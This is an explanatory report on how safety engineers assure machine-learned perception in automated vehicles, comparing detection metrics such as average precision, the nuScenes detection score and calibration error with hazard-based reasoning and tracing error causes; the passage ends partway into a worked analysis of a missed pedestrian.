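# Model-quality metrics and error-cause analysis in the safety assurance of machine-learned perception

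## What has to be shown before a perception system can be called safe?

An automated vehicle needs a description of its surroundings before it can steer or brake. The perception component is the software that produces this description, such as a list of detected objects, from camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers now build most perception components by machine learning. They adjust a model's millions of numerical parameters until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Safety assurance means showing, with reasons and evidence, that a system containing such a component does not expose people to unacceptable danger.

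Machine-learning researchers compare a model's outputs with ground truth, the labels they take as correct, and report a score. Safety engineers start from the harm that a system could do and work back to its possible causes. They cannot answer their questions with a test-set score, but their arguments are incomplete without a score or better evidence.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

In an illustrative case, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead in its lane. If the car's camera delivers ten frames a second, the car covers two metres between frames and receives 50 frames before it reaches the stopped vehicle.

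Each frame is a grid of pixel values. The detector, a neural network, takes the frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then links boxes across frames into objects with a position and a speed. This lets it keep an object when the detector misses it for a frame or two, and drop a box that appears in only one frame. Real vehicles combine several such streams. The typical architecture in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, has eight separate vision components that feed a fusion stage. The planner takes the list of objects and computes a path and a speed, which the controller converts into steering and brake commands. In this design the planner receives only the list, not the pixels, so if the stopped vehicle is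 missing from the list, the planner computes a path straight through that vehicle.

At a braking rate of 6 m/s² the car needs about 33 metres to stop, so it has to start braking by frame 33. Missing the vehicle in frame 5 has no effect if the detector finds it in frame 6. But if the detector misses the vehicle in all of the first 39 frames, only 20 metres remain, and the car hits it at around 45 km/h. A test that scores each frame separately would penalise 39 misses scattered over an hour of driving just as heavily, even though they might harm nobody.

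Missing a real object is often more dangerous than a false positive, but a car that brakes hard for a vehicle that does not exist may be hit from behind. Simon Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that later processing can filter out sporadic errors more easily than consecutive ones, and that it may have more trouble detecting misses than false positives.

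### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard is a behaviour or state of the system that can lead to harm in some situation. For example, a car failing to brake for a stopped vehicle is a hazard, which a missed detection or a leaking brake line could cause.

The National Academies committee adapts its other definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51. Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a very rare reactor meltdown can be compared with a fairly common car crash. No system has zero risk. Safety means that the risk is below a level society tolerates, which depends on context. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft in military use than from the same aircraft in commercial use. An acceptance criterion turns the tolerable level into something engineers can check, such as a maximum failure rate.

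Engineers work in a fairly fixed order. They list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, devise safeguards, write requirements, build the system, test it against those requirements and monitor it in service. They collect the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the car above, the top claim might be that it hits stopped vehicles less often than some agreed rate. Claims about the detector, the tracker and the brakes would support that claim, and each would need its own evidence.

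Whether a system can be called safe depends heavily on its stated use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate, for instance motorways in daylight and good weather. A narrow ODD makes the safety argument easier, but the car must then recognise when it has left the ODD. The National Academies committee points out that if this check relies on machine-learned vision, it will make errors too.

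Requirements are harder to write for a learned component than for ordinary software. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" looks like a requirement, but Burton shows how much it leaves open. What counts as a pedestrian? From what distance, and how far hidden behind a parked car? How many wrong frames in a row can the system tolerate before it does something unsafe? He writes the completed requirement as a contract. Whenever an input *i* satisfies a set of assumptions *A* about the operating conditions, the system's output must satisfy a set of guarantees *G*. Nobody can prove this for every possible camera image, so he relaxes it to a probability:

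P(*G* holds | *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

Here *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold. This probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the ODD, which is a problem because nobody knows those frequencies for a public road. A failure rate measured on a test set with few dusk scenes can differ greatly from the rate at dusk.

### Broken, or not good enough

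Suppose the car in the example did hit the stopped vehicle. A camera cable may have come loose, a memory chip may have corrupted a value, or a programmer may have made a mistake in the braking code. Functional safety covers malfunctions like these, and its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Its methods assume that the designers know what correct behaviour is and that the danger comes from departures from it.

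Suppose the camera was clean and the processor computed every number correctly, but the detector still returned no box because the obstacle was an overturned lorry and the training images contained almost none. The detector has a functional insufficiency, which is a limitation in a system's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken. The overturned lorry is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the limitation into an actual error.

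ISO, the international standards body, wrote a separate standard for this case, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These include insufficient specifications, such as requirements that don't specify that overturned lorries count as vehicles, as well as insufficient performance. The 2019 predecessor of the same title excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, so the two standards cover different sources of risk. A manufacturer needs both because, according to the introduction to the 2022 text, acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies.

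Most concerns about machine-learned perception fall under ISO 21448. Established software checks look for faults such as division by zero or a bad memory reference. Burton observes that engineers can apply these checks to the programs that train and run a model, but that the checks are poorly suited to finding the limitations of the model itself. The National Academies committee lists several sources of these limitations. Distant objects, fog and low light make images ambiguous. Training data has gaps, and human annotators misplace boxes or forget them. Learning methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. They also pick up accidental regularities. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

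ISO 21448 asks for quantitative acceptance criteria and for validation targets, the measurable values that support a claim that a system meets those criteria. This requirement does not mean that anyone knows which measurements of a neural network would support such a claim.

### Arguments without evidence, metrics without arguments

Burton, a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, addressed this missing knowledge by asking why years of respectable work had produced no consensus that machine-learned systems can meet the safety requirements of modern automated systems. He gives two reasons. Safety researchers had described processes and argument structures for machine learning, but had not set detailed criteria for the evidence these require. Machine-learning researchers had developed metrics and methods that each improved a single property of a model,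 but it remained unclear whether these could together achieve an acceptable level of safety.

A safety case might thus contain the claim "the detector is sufficiently robust" with no evidence to support it. A machine-learning paper might report that a new training method makes a detector more resistant to image noise without estimating how many dangerous misses this prevents. Burton asks anyone proposing a method to show both that it measures or improves the property in question and that it lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures. The second is much harder to show, and a benchmark score alone is not enough.

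This is one expert's diagnosis, and he did not test it by counting papers. But he includes his own earlier work on assurance cases in the literature he finds inadequate.

### Two engineering cultures

Three years later the National Academies committee, led by the control theorist George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania and funded by Open Philanthropy, came to a similar view. Its first finding is that the machine-learning and safety-engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures" and must reconcile them. According to the committee, machine-learning research has studied components almost entirely in isolation, and does not generally use formal specifications or systematically analyze how each part can fail. Neural networks also largely lack the interpretability and traceability to requirements that safety engineering demands.

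The committee also separates learner-centric evaluation, which assesses the model and its learning algorithm, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses the whole system where people will use it. It finds the larger gap in application-centric evaluation and says that generalised performance metrics are usually not enough to judge safety.

*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports how two members described the difference between the fields at a webinar on the study. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, said that his field has generally cared about average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high. Pappas said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want one model that generalises to every environment.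 On this account, a very broad training set, which a machine-learning researcher counts as a strength, can make it harder to say where the model is fit for use.

### Why 97 percent and one in a billion do not compare

The National Academies committee compares the accuracy of the best vision algorithm with a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a photograph. The baseline is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. That conclusion is very likely true, but the comparison does not establish it because the two figures have different units.

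The 97.0 percent figure is a share of photographs and does not account for time, distance or consequences. It is also generous. The committee takes it from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), which reports 84.3 percent when only the model's single best guess counts, so 97.0 percent is probably the share of images for which the right label was among the top five guesses. A 2019 paper is also an odd source for the state of the art in 2025.

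The 10⁻⁹ figure has no unit. In another chapter, the National Academies committee repeats the comparison with 95 percent but adds an extra nine to the safety figure, which changes one in a billion to one in ten billion. Aviation engineers express very small failure probabilities per unit of time. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. Such a figure describes how often a system, including its backups, fails in a way that matters.

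A rough conversion shows why a detector's error rate per frame can't be compared directly with a limit on accidents per hour. A camera at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector got 3 percent of them wrong, it would make about 1,080 errors an hour, and the car might still complete the hour without incident because the tracker bridged the gaps or the objects were nowhere near its path. If every wrong frame caused an accident, however, a limit of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour would allow only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per frame. The real requirement on the detector lies somewhere between these extremes and depends on how long errors last, how often they coincide with a dangerous situation, and what else in the car can catch them.

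The committee's remedy fits this reading better than its arithmetic does. The committee wants engineers to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though no learned component can do so alone. For example, a car could have radar and lidar that still work when the camera fails, or a detector that reports its uncertainty reliably enough for the car to slow down in response.

### What a count of papers found

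Earlier evidence of the divide comes from a literature survey, *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021). The team suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than anyone was examining the consequences. They searched 16 conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning for papers from 2015–2020 whose titles paired a word such as "safety" or "risk" with a machine-learning term. They then read further into the matches and added relevant papers that they already knew.

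They ended with 140 papers, some of which they counted under more than one heading:

| Topic of the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 |
| Safety of systems that contain machine learning | 36 |
| Machine learning as a tool for analysing safety | 74 |

The expected gap between the top two rows did not appear. Askarpour and colleagues doubted this result because their search could have missed papers on topics such as pedestrian detection that never use the word "safety". They therefore added two transport conferences, the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium and the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, and searched these for machine-learning terms alone. This search showed a clear gap. In six years, the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium had published no papers that they classed as being about the safety of systems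 containing machine learning, and the other conference had published only a couple. They concluded that their hypothesis would have held generally before 2020, when such papers became more common, and that it still held for cars.

The result for cars deserves some caution because people who study the safety of learned driving functions may publish elsewhere. The survey itself lists several such papers at SAFECOMP, a safety conference, and its sample did not include the major computer-vision conferences, where much of the work on detectors appears. The count of 74 papers in the bottom row is also probably inflated, since the search terms included Bayesian networks and Markov processes, which reliability engineers used long before the current wave of machine learning. The survey still supports a narrower finding, that hardly any papers at two leading conferences on intelligent vehicles examined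 whether the learned parts were safe.

Standards have changed since then. According to the survey, existing standards, including ISO 26262, were inadequate for systems that engineers build from data. ISO published the first full edition of ISO 21448 the following year and has listed it for revision since October 2025. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Burton wrote and has since been published. The research communities seem to have changed less. The National Academies committee, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, still saw "minimal interaction" between them. It gives no count of papers with that judgement, so its account doesn't show whether the rise of 2020 continued.

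## What do machine-learning metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

A detector's score starts with a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. Annotators have drawn a ground-truth box around each pedestrian in the test images, and the detector has produced boxes of its own. The two hardly ever coincide to the pixel, so researchers measure their overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a detected box *D* and a ground-truth box *G* share, divided by the area that they cover together:

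IoU = area(*D* ∩ *G*) / area(*D* ∪ *G*)

Suppose the annotated pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection passes the common threshold of 0.5 but would fail the 0.7 threshold that KITTI, an older driving benchmark, sets for cars.

### From boxes to average precision

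Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, describe the rest of the standard procedure. Each labelled object can match at most one detection, which must have the right class and enough overlap. If several detections qualify, the one with the highest overlap becomes the true positive and the others become false positives, so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error. The evaluation software then collects the detections of one class from the whole test set, sorts them by confidence and works down the list. At each step it computes two ratios:

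precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)  recall = *TP* / *N*

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives so far, and *N* is the number of labelled objects in the class. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, so the miss rate is one minus recall.

Here is an invented test set with five pedestrians and six detections:

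| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | no | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The software first smooths the curve by giving each recall level the highest precision at that level or any higher one. In the example, the smoothed precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, 0.75 up to 0.6 and 0.67 up to 0.8. It is zero after that because the detector did not find the fifth pedestrian at any confidence. AP is therefore 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

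AP combines results from every confidence threshold, but a car's detector runs at only one. At a threshold of 0.6, this detector finds three of the five pedestrians. At 0.3, it finds four but produces one more false positive. The AP of 0.68 does not determine either result.

Bolya and colleagues conclude that COCO's average over IoU thresholds is heavily biased towards localisation errors. When they rescored one set of detections from Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, AP fell from 61.7 percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 12.0 percent at 0.9, only because the higher threshold requires boxes to fit more tightly. A method can therefore raise its COCO score by tightening its boxes, without detecting any more pedestrians.

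### A score made for driving

Overlap works badly for pedestrians in three dimensions because a person takes up so little ground that a small position error brings the overlap to zero. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. It matches a detection to an object if their centres lie within a set distance on the ground, and averages AP over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over ten classes. Under the older overlap rule, the camera-only detectors tested in the paper all scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, which made it impossible to rank them on those classes.

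The new rule is lenient at its loosest threshold, 4 metres. A lane is roughly three and a half metres wide, so a pedestrian standing in the lane counts as found even if the detector places them on the pavement. The stricter thresholds penalise this error, but the metric averages their scores with the 4-metre score.

Caesar and colleagues wanted the score to reflect how well a detector measures an object as well as whether it finds it. For matched objects they compute five average errors: position in metres, size, orientation in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as sitting or standing. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines these errors, written mTP, with mAP:

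NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, mTP))]

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mean average precision (mAP) with measures of error, including velocity error, so it can separate detectors with similar mAP. In the nuScenes paper, PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses only cameras, had nearly the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4 percent, but PointPillars had the higher NDS, 45.3 against 38.4. Much of the gap came from velocity, where the average error was 0.32 m/s for PointPillars and 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS. Because the formula caps each error at 1, MonoDIS scored zero for velocity, and it would have scored the same with an error of 15 m/s.

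The nearly equal mAP scores also hide large, safety-relevant differences between classes. PointPillars reached 59.7 percent AP on pedestrians, compared with 37.0 percent for MonoDIS. On bicycles, PointPillars hardly detected anything, reaching only 1.1 percent AP, while MonoDIS reached 24.5 percent.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a danger-weighted score, slightly overstates its objection that standard metrics neglect object types and velocities, because mAP averages over types and NDS includes velocity. The problem is that mAP weights all types equally. Pedestrians and traffic cones each make up a tenth of nuScenes mAP, so a detector that loses ten points on pedestrians and gains ten on cones keeps the same mAP. However, equal weights ensure that rare classes affect the score. The most common class in nuScenes has about 10,000 times as many labels as the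 rarest, so a score that pooled all objects would barely reflect the rare ones.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses the protocol unchanged, including the four distances and the half weight for mAP.

### Confidence that matches reality

A planner that slows down when detection confidence is low needs calibrated confidence scores. A detector is calibrated if about 90 percent of its detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, about 60 percent of those with 0.6, and so on. AP does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave AP unchanged.

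Researchers commonly measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *n* detections into bins by confidence and compare, in each bin *B*, the share of correct detections with the average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) × |correct(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

If a bin holds 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

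A neural network's raw outputs often look like probabilities because a final step scales them to add up to one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, warns that this scaling does not make the outputs match observed frequencies. It describes an alternative called conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration dataset to attach confidence levels to new predictions. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also cautions that a network's prediction probability doesn't fully represent its uncertainty and so can't guarantee that a system will predict its own failures.

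Good calibration would still leave two problems. First, calibration error is also an average. Suppose a detector reports 0.9 confidence for every detection and is right 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at dusk. If six in seven of its detections come from daytime, it is right 90 percent of the time overall and its calibration error is zero, even though it is badly overconfident at dusk. Second, a missed pedestrian has no box, and therefore no confidence score to calibrate.

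### Two detectors with the same recall

In a hypothetical example, two detectors process the same drives at ten frames a second, in a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The test set contains 1,000 labelled pedestrian instances, each of which is one person in one frame, and each detector misses 50 of them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed instances | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
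| Recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| People affected | 50 | 2 |
| Longest run of missed frames | 1 (0.1 s) | 25 (2.5 s) |
| Distance when the misses begin | over 60 m | 25 m |

If both detectors also produce the same false positives and the same pattern of confidence scores, their AP is equal as well.

Detector A loses a distant person for a tenth of a second, during which the car moves one metre. The tracker keeps the person on its list, and the car, which needs about 8 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², still has more than 50 metres to spare. Detector B loses two people for two and a half seconds each. One is walking along the pavement, and the miss has no consequence. The other is standing in the lane 25 metres ahead, and the car covers that distance during the miss and reaches the person without braking.

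Recall leaves out how far away the missed person was, how long the miss lasted and whether the person was in the car's way. It also leaves out how the errors depend on one another, which is easy to overlook and can be the most misleading omission. Consecutive frames are nearly the same picture, so whatever made the person hard to detect in one frame is usually still there in the next. Someone who knew only that the detectors miss 5 percent of instances, and who treated frames as independent, would put the chance of 25 misses in a row at 0.05²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³³, and would wrongly call Detector B's failure impossible.

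Because labelled objects are not independent of each other, test sets also provide less evidence than their size suggests. The nuScenes validation set contains roughly 122,000 labelled objects within range, but they come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving, and the same parked car may be counted dozens of times. Annotators labelled two frames a second, so a detection gap shorter than half a second can fall between two scored frames and not affect the score.

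Caesar and colleagues' benchmark includes two duration measures for trackers, the time until the system first detects an object and the longest gap in that object's track, because many short interruptions may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. The camera-based MonoDIS had the shortest gaps of the three systems they compared, even though it broke up its tracks the most often and was a much weaker detector than the leading lidar system. They suggest that camera methods may be less likely to lose an object for long. If that is right, a safety engineer might prefer the system with the lower score. But the benchmark's main tracking score combines counts of misses, false positives and identity mix-ups, so the length of a gap does not determine the ranking. Both duration measures are also averages over all tracks, so one long gap close to the car may have little effect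 on them.

### Why a low average loss is not safety

Averages enter earlier than the test, because training relies on them too. A loss function *L* turns the difference between a model's output and the correct label into a number. For a model *h*, inputs *X* and labels *Y*, machine-learning researchers call the expected loss the risk:

*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)]

Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs and labels, so training minimises the average over *m* labelled examples instead:

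*R*_emp(*h*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

This "risk" is an average prediction error and does not measure injuries. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, compares it with an engineering definition of safety: reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing how often an event occurs. Under this definition, an event is harmful only if its consequences are severe enough.

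Minimising average loss falls short of that definition in several ways. The training examples may not come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and the designers may be unable to find out which conditions they represent. Even a representative sample contains few or no examples of rare kinds of input, so the model's output for those inputs depends on the built-in tendencies of the learning method rather than on data. The mathematics that links average loss to expected loss also requires a large number of cases, but a system in use meets a finite set and may do much worse on it than its expected loss suggests.

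Varshney's remaining objection is that the loss function *L* depends only on the prediction and the label. The harm an error does to people often depends on the input as well, so he argues that the loss may have to take the form *L*(*x*, *h*(*x*), *y*). For Detector B, the miss on the pavement and the miss in the lane have the same prediction and the same label, and differ only in the input.

This argument rests on definitions rather than an experiment, and some parts of it apply to driving better than others. The point about small numbers fits Varshney's example of a medical model that doctors use on a handful of patients. A car's detector processes tens of thousands of frames an hour, so the law of large numbers works quite well for ordinary frames. It provides no assurance about overturned lorries, which the car may meet once or never. Varshney also divides applications into consequential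 ones with scarce data, such as diagnosis and prison sentencing, and harmless ones with abundant data, such as choosing which news story a website shows first. Perception for driving fits neither group because it is consequential and has abundant data.

In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues grade a pedestrian detector's errors by severity. A missed pedestrian is catastrophic, while a false detection, which could cause needless abrupt braking, is only "major". The usual loss functions do not reflect this difference. Delseny and colleagues consider a loss that measures harm in context, so that training minimises E[*L*(*X*, *h*(*X*), *Y*)]. They note that this does not match the aircraft standard ARP4754A, which treats severity and probability separately and sets a maximum likelihood for each level of severity. An expected value adds all harms together, so a model could count as safer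 even if it made a few more fatal errors, provided it made many fewer minor ones. A harm-weighted loss is also an average over the training examples, so it does not account for scenes missing from them.

### What researchers report

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examines whether published evaluations go well beyond a single average. The Google team drew 200 papers from leading conferences: 100 from ACL (language, 2017–2021), 75 from CVPR (computer vision, 2019–2021) and 25 from MICCAI (medical images, 2021). They recorded which metrics each paper used, where its test data came from, and whether it reported statistical significance or error bars. All but five of the papers evaluated a model.

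| | ACL | CVPR | MICCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that evaluate a model | 97 | 73 | 25 |
| Test data from the same distribution as the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 |
| Test data from a different distribution | 28 | 21 | 4 |
| Statistical significance reported | 24 | 0 | 7 |
| Error bars or similar reported | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Of the 73 CVPR papers, the group most relevant to perception, 72 tested on data that resembled the training data, and none reported whether its improvement was statistically significant. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that papers rarely broke results down by subgroup or analysed individual errors, and that the popular metrics mostly did not distinguish kinds of error. For instance, swapping the numbers of misses and false positives does not change the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

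"Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice" describes six assumptions that together could lead someone to treat machine-learning metrics as a measure of fitness for use: only consequences matter; the model's surroundings can be reduced to inputs and labels; the evaluation can ignore the input once the model has made its prediction; impacts can be expressed as numbers and averaged; all failures are equally bad; and the test data resemble the data in use. Under these assumptions, assessing how a model will affect the world requires only the probability that its output equals the label. The paper calls the third assumption "input myopia" and gives the example of a vision model that fails to recognise a pedestrian. An evaluation should distinguish a failure to recognise one on the sidewalk from a failure to recognise one crossing the road.

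This evidence is limited because half of the sampled papers are about language, none are specific to driving, and the newest date from 2021. The team members divided the papers among themselves, so many classifications may rest on one person's reading, but the broad pattern is too lopsided for this to matter much. A count of published papers also can't show what companies measure in private.

Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish learner-centric from application-centric evaluation, as the National Academies committee later did. They accept that researchers comparing two learning algorithms should test both on data like their training data, but they object to using the results to decide whether to use a model in an application. For that decision, they recommend reporting pairs of precision and recall at a range of thresholds rather than a summary such as mAP, reporting misses and false positives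 separately where the harms are not comparable, and paying special attention to rare inputs.

### The field's own error analysis

Shared benchmarks gave research groups a way to settle whose detector was better, which they had lacked before. Mohseni and colleagues say that evaluation on held-out test sets has let many fields monitor their progress. On nuScenes, the best lidar entry in the 2019 challenge reached an NDS of 63.3, against 45.3 for the PointPillars baseline. The benchmark also showed that too little training data can hide a difference between detectors. With about as much training data as KITTI offers, PointPillars did no better than a simple camera-based detector, and it pulled clearly ahead only when both had more.

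Researchers have long studied the errors behind a detector's score. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem et al., 2012) analysed two types of detector on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of labelled photographs. It examined how performance changed with an object's size, shape, viewpoint, visible parts and occlusion (how much of it something else hides). It also sorted false positives into poorly placed boxes and confusion with similar objects, other objects or background. Sensitivity to size, poor placement and confusion with similar objects mattered most. A later survey, *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes how such an analysis sorts the objects in each category into five size groups, from the smallest tenth to the largest tenth. This breakdown is useful for driving because distant pedestrians look small in the image.

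Hoiem's method needed extra labels and treated misses separately from false positives. Bolya and colleagues designed TIDE, a software toolbox, to avoid both problems. It sorts every error into one of six types, then calculates how much AP would rise if the detector never made that type of error. The gains below are for Mask R-CNN on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5, where its AP was 61.7.

| Error type | What happened | Gain in AP if corrected |
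|---|---|---|
| Classification | Well-placed box, wrong class | 3.3 |
| Localisation | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | Extra box on an object that already has a match | 0.2 |
| Background | IoU of 0.1 or less with every object | 4.1 |
| Missed | Undetected object that classification and localisation errors do not explain | 7.0 |

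The software calculates the figure for localisation, for example, by moving each badly placed box onto its object and recomputing AP. It restores the original detections before correcting the next type. Earlier tools corrected the types one after another without resetting, and Bolya and colleagues show that this inflates the figure for whichever type comes last. Correcting everything at once would raise AP to 100, but the gains in the table add up to only 22 points because fixing several types together raises AP by more than the sum of their separate gains.

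The breakdown can reveal changes that do not show in the total. One published technique adjusts Mask R-CNN's confidence scores according to how well each object's outline seems to fit. It raised AP for the outlines by only 0.2 points, but TIDE showed that the AP lost to localisation errors had fallen by 1.5 points, while the losses from classification, background and missed-object errors had all risen.

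These categories describe the form of an error, not its cause. A "missed" pedestrian may have been wearing dark clothes at night, standing behind a van, or using a type of wheelchair absent from the training images. All three cases get the same entry in the table because TIDE deliberately uses no properties of the input beyond those used in training, as the survey *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) points out. This lets TIDE run on any dataset, but it leaves out the weather, lighting and occlusion that Hoiem and colleagues had begun to examine.

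Errors attributed to a detector sometimes come from the labels. Bolya and colleagues found that bad labels explained 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and 30 of its 100 most confident localisation errors. In one picture, the detector had found doughnuts that the annotators had not marked. They identified the bad labels by looking at the pictures, since the background category includes both real false alarms and correct detections of unlabelled objects.

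*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced misses through the internal stages of detectors and found that what TIDE labels a localisation error mostly reflects a failure in the component that assigns classes. An engineer who responds to a high localisation figure by improving the placement of boxes would therefore often be working on the wrong part of the detector. This analysis gets closer to a cause, but it covers only the network itself and doesn't explain why the class component failed on a particular person in a particular street.

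Methods that search for weak subgroups start with the images rather than predefined labels. A typical method uses a neural network to turn each test object into a list of numbers, groups objects whose numbers are similar, and ranks the groups by miss rate. Someone then looks at the worst group and tries to name what its members share. Such a search on Detector B might reveal a high miss rate for people with umbrellas at night, a combination nobody had thought to label.

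The search can find only groups that are in the test set, and it can flag groups that look weak only by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians everywhere, and the search forms 100 groups of 50 unrelated pedestrians. On average, about one group will have seven or more misses by chance, an apparent miss rate of at least 14 percent. Engineers therefore need fresh data to confirm that a flagged group is weak. A confirmed group is a good candidate for a triggering condition, but the grouping does not show whether the umbrella, the darkness or a gap in the training data caused the misses.

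## How do safety engineers trace a perception error to its cause?

If a detector often misses people with umbrellas at night, an engineer has to know the cause before choosing a remedy. Safety engineers had methods for tracing causes long before cars used neural networks. Many of these methods build on three concepts that *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines.

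A failure occurs when a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a programmer wrote a speed calculation that goes wrong for negative numbers. This fault is dormant while the car drives forwards. When the car reverses, a negative number activates the fault and puts a wrong speed in memory, which is an error. The error may never lead to a failure, because the software might overwrite the value before anything uses it, or a second speed sensor might supply the right one.

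The chain repeats from component to component, because one component's failure is a fault for the next. When the detector fails to draw a box around a pedestrian, the tracker receives a faulty input. If the tracker then drops the pedestrian from its list, the planner receives a faulty input too. What counts as the cause therefore depends on where someone draws the boundary. An engineer working on the brakes can stop at "the detector missed a person", but the detector's engineer starts there and looks for the reason.

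### An insufficiency in place of a bug

Burton adapts this chain to trained models by replacing the programming mistake with a limitation in the model, which can stay dormant for just as long.

| Avižienis and colleagues | Burton | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the fault | Cause, such as a limit of the training data or the architecture | Hardly any training images show people under umbrellas |
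| Dormant fault | Insufficiency in the model | The detector does not recognise people whose head and shoulders are out of view |
| Activation pattern | Triggering condition | Someone with an umbrella steps into the lane |
| Error | Erroneous model output | The detector returns no box |
| Failure | Unsafe action, because later processing did not compensate | The car does not brake |

Burton lists other possible causes besides gaps in the data. One is distributional shift, where conditions on the road differ from those in the training data. Another is ontological uncertainty, where the developers do not know enough about what the system will encounter. A third is a lack of scalable oversight, where people cannot supply or check the right answer for every case that matters.

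Engineers can break the chain from cause to failure in several places. Burton arranges the options in a form of bow-tie diagram, a standard safety drawing with causes on the left, consequences on the right and countermeasures in between. Design-time measures, such as collecting more varied images, act on the causes. Operation-time measures, such as comparing the camera's output with another sensor's, stop the remaining errors from becoming failures. He also asks analysts to record anything that could weaken a measure, such as being unable to obtain the images needed to correct a bias.

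### One missed pedestrian, from both directions

For 25 frames, Detector B lost a person standing in the lane, starting when the person was 25 metres ahead of a car moving at 10 m/s. Safety engineers can analyse such a miss by working forwards from the detector or backwards from the collision.

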